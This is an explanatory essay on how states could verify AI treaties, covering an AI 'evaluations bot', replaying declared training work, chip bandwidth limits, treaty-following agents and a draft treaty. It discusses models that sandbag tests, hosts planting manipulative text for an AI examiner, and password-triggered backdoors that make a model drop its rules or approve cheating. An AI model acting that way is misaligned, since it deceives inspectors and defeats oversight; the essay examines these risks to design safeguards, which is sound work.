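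An AI treaty might limit what a model can do or how much computing power is used to train it, and inspectors cannot check either limit by looking at a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both were prepared to spend heavily on cheating. One of its suggestions is an "evaluations bot", which would use an AI system as the information barrier.

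To test a model thoroughly, an examiner may have to retrain it and run repeated experiments on it, which requires direct access to its weights. A state would be reluctant to give a foreign official that access. The two states could instead jointly design an AI examiner that works inside a sealed facility and releases only the result.

Scher and Thiergart say the proposal depends on three conditions. The bot must be competent, which includes noticing when a model deliberately underperforms. It must be trustworthy, with no hidden instruction to leak secrets or favour one side. It must also be robust, because the host could fill its own files with text designed to manipulate the bot. Models have improved greatly since 2024, which helps most with competence and less with trustworthiness. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy.

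The second proposal is to check what a data centre's chips have been doing. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the data, the settings, the random seed and regular copies of the model's weights. The inspectors choose some segments of the declared work and repeat them in a data centre that both states trust not to leak. If the weights at the end of a segment match the record, the operator has described that segment correctly.

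Inspectors can catch extensive false reporting by repeating a small part of the declared work. Suppose the operator declares 1,000 segments and 50 are false. If the inspectors repeat 60 at random, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Different chips can produce slightly different numbers, so the states would also have to agree on how closely the results must match.

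The inspectors then add up the verified work and see how much chip time is unaccounted for. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the operator could have used at most 300,000 for something else. That would be too little for a banned training run that needs 2 million. But the operator could spread the run over seven months, so the inspectors have to keep a running total of the unaccounted hours.

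Honest operators can also use more operations than a training job requires, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A job that requires 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that claimed to repeat calculations but did not could use a third of the declared operations for something else.

The greatest difficulty is the trusted data centre. States would have to send it model weights and code, which might by then be among their most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the secure hardware in current AI chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. They suggest that staff might have to live on site with little outside contact.

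A cruder check, similar to counting missiles, avoids this problem by measuring how much data chips exchange. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive short texts. Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. A group of 128 chips needed about 85 kilobytes a second to receive text, but 131 gigabytes a second in each direction to take part in ordinary training, which is 1.5 million times as much. Allowing for training methods that communicate less, they suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes a second between groups.

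Inspectors could enforce the limit with special network equipment and cameras, without reading any code. But loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need a faster connection. New training methods could also make the limit useless. Scher and Thiergart offer the figure only as an illustration.

### When the treaty is the prompt

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the AI agents states use should carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. The treaty's text would then serve as a joint specification, because both states' agents would follow the same words. The proposal is meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and to stop agents from exploiting loopholes.

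Suppose a treaty forbids agents to "attack critical infrastructure", and a government orders its agent to map the control network of a rival's power grid. One state may see this as preparation for an attack, and the other as ordinary spying. If each state trains its own agents, it can teach them its own reading, and both states can truthfully claim that their agents follow the treaty.

The article considers two ways to settle a treaty's meaning. One is that agents could apply the usual rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require interpreting a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. These rules would exclude some far-fetched readings, but competent lawyers who apply them still disagree. A treaty may also exist in two languages, and both versions normally carry equal weight. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found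 that models' answers to legal questions are also unstable.

The states could instead write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and create a body to arbitrate disputes. They could also attach several hundred worked examples and require every agent to give the agreed answers. For cases nobody foresaw, they need a rule that applies until the arbitrators decide. The safest rule is that an agent must refuse any action that either state's reading forbids. A state could abuse this rule by inventing very broad prohibitions, but the same prohibitions would then bind its own agents. This would deter abuse only if both states rely on their agents to a similar degree.

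The article also argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. A government could not then escape blame by saying its agent had misread the treaty.

Even a perfect interpretation of the treaty would not help if a state secretly used other agents. Scher and Thiergart, discussing a similar idea, warn that a developer could train a model to drop its rules when given a password, or retrain it to remove them. Treaty-following agents could make accidental violations rarer, but rivals would still have to inspect how each state trained its agents and which ones it was running.

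### What exists and what is only proposed

The time estimates in this table come from Scher and Thiergart and date from November 2024.

| Part | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Counting missiles and inspecting bases | States have done this for decades |
| Template matching | A US plant has used it since 1994, on US plutonium |
| British-Norwegian information barrier | Laboratory prototype, tested on plutonium |
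| Zero-knowledge comparison | Laboratory experiment with metal cubes |
| Counting AI chips, interviewing staff, limiting connections between chips | Proposed for AI; feasible in under a year |
| Repeating declared AI work | Proposed; one to five years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Proposed; one to six years |
| AI systems that examine secrets, such as the evaluations bot | Proposed; one to four years |
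| AI agents that reliably follow international agreements | Proposed; "1–100? years" |

The range in the last row is wide because the difficulty depends on how capable the agents are. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research might be enough for the models of 2024, but that the problem could be extremely hard for much more advanced ones.

### The case against a shared AI inspector

Two superpowers could not agree on a chip for a radiation detector, so they seem unlikely to trust a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. One of them might have trained it to approve any data centre whose records contain a certain password. Testing would probably not find the password. If it were a string of eight letters and digits, there would be about 218 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about seven years.

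Random selection doesn't help here either. If the inspectors take apart 19 copies of a model, they find the same numbers in each, and nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads the circuit of a 6502 processor. One state may also be better at hiding and finding flaws, which gives the other good reason to fear a jointly built model even after its own experts have found nothing wrong.

The states could answer part of this objection by building the model in the open. They could agree on the training data, jointly generate the random choices used in training, and repeat parts of the training to confirm that nobody had added anything. This would make it much harder to plant a password, but the weaker state would still worry that the data both sides had approved contained a subtle pattern.

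A better design would not require both states to trust the same model. The inspecting state could build the examining model itself, so it would have little reason to fear a hidden instruction to approve everything. The host would fear only a leak, which it could prevent by letting out only a pass-or-fail answer, a single bit. A processor simple enough for experts to check completely could control the output and release that bit at a fixed time, so that the timing reveals nothing.

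The host would also have to limit the number of answers. An examiner that gave a million verdicts could hide up to 125 kilobytes in the pattern of its answers, which is enough for a secret document but far too little for the weights of a large model.

The two states could apply the same principle to a working data centre without sharing any chips. A glass splitter on the fibre-optic cable would give each of them a copy of everything that leaves the building. The inspectors' computer would stay inside and send out only fingerprints of those outputs, after the host had checked them. The inspectors could later pick outputs at random, and both sides' computers, in a sealed room, would repeat the work that produced them. If 300 random checks found no violation, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the outputs broke the rules. The components exist, but the complete system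 is only a proposal. It is better suited to models answering questions than to models in training.

This arrangement still allows false accusations. The inspecting state's examiner could report a violation that never happened, and a one-bit report contains no evidence for the host to rebut. The host could run its own examiner on the same files, but if the two disagree, people have to look at the evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee in an isolated room inspect suspicious requests to a model, which is a related problem. They also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which depends on an AI system.

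The sceptic's strongest point is that no court has authority over the parties. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that shows how hard this is to fix. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. The council could also arbitrate disputes. If arbitration requires unanimity too, a state accused of cheating could block a finding against it.

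The draft handles deadlock better before a training run than after a violation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and larger runs would be illegal. A facility that could not show what its chips were doing would have to shut down. The host therefore loses if it is unclear about how it uses its chips, whereas a producing party in a US lawsuit can usually keep its own method if negotiations fail. Either state could refuse approval just to hold the other back, but it would have to expect the same in return.

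If the council failed to resolve a dispute, the draft would let states respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military or cyber attacks on the facility. A state could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.
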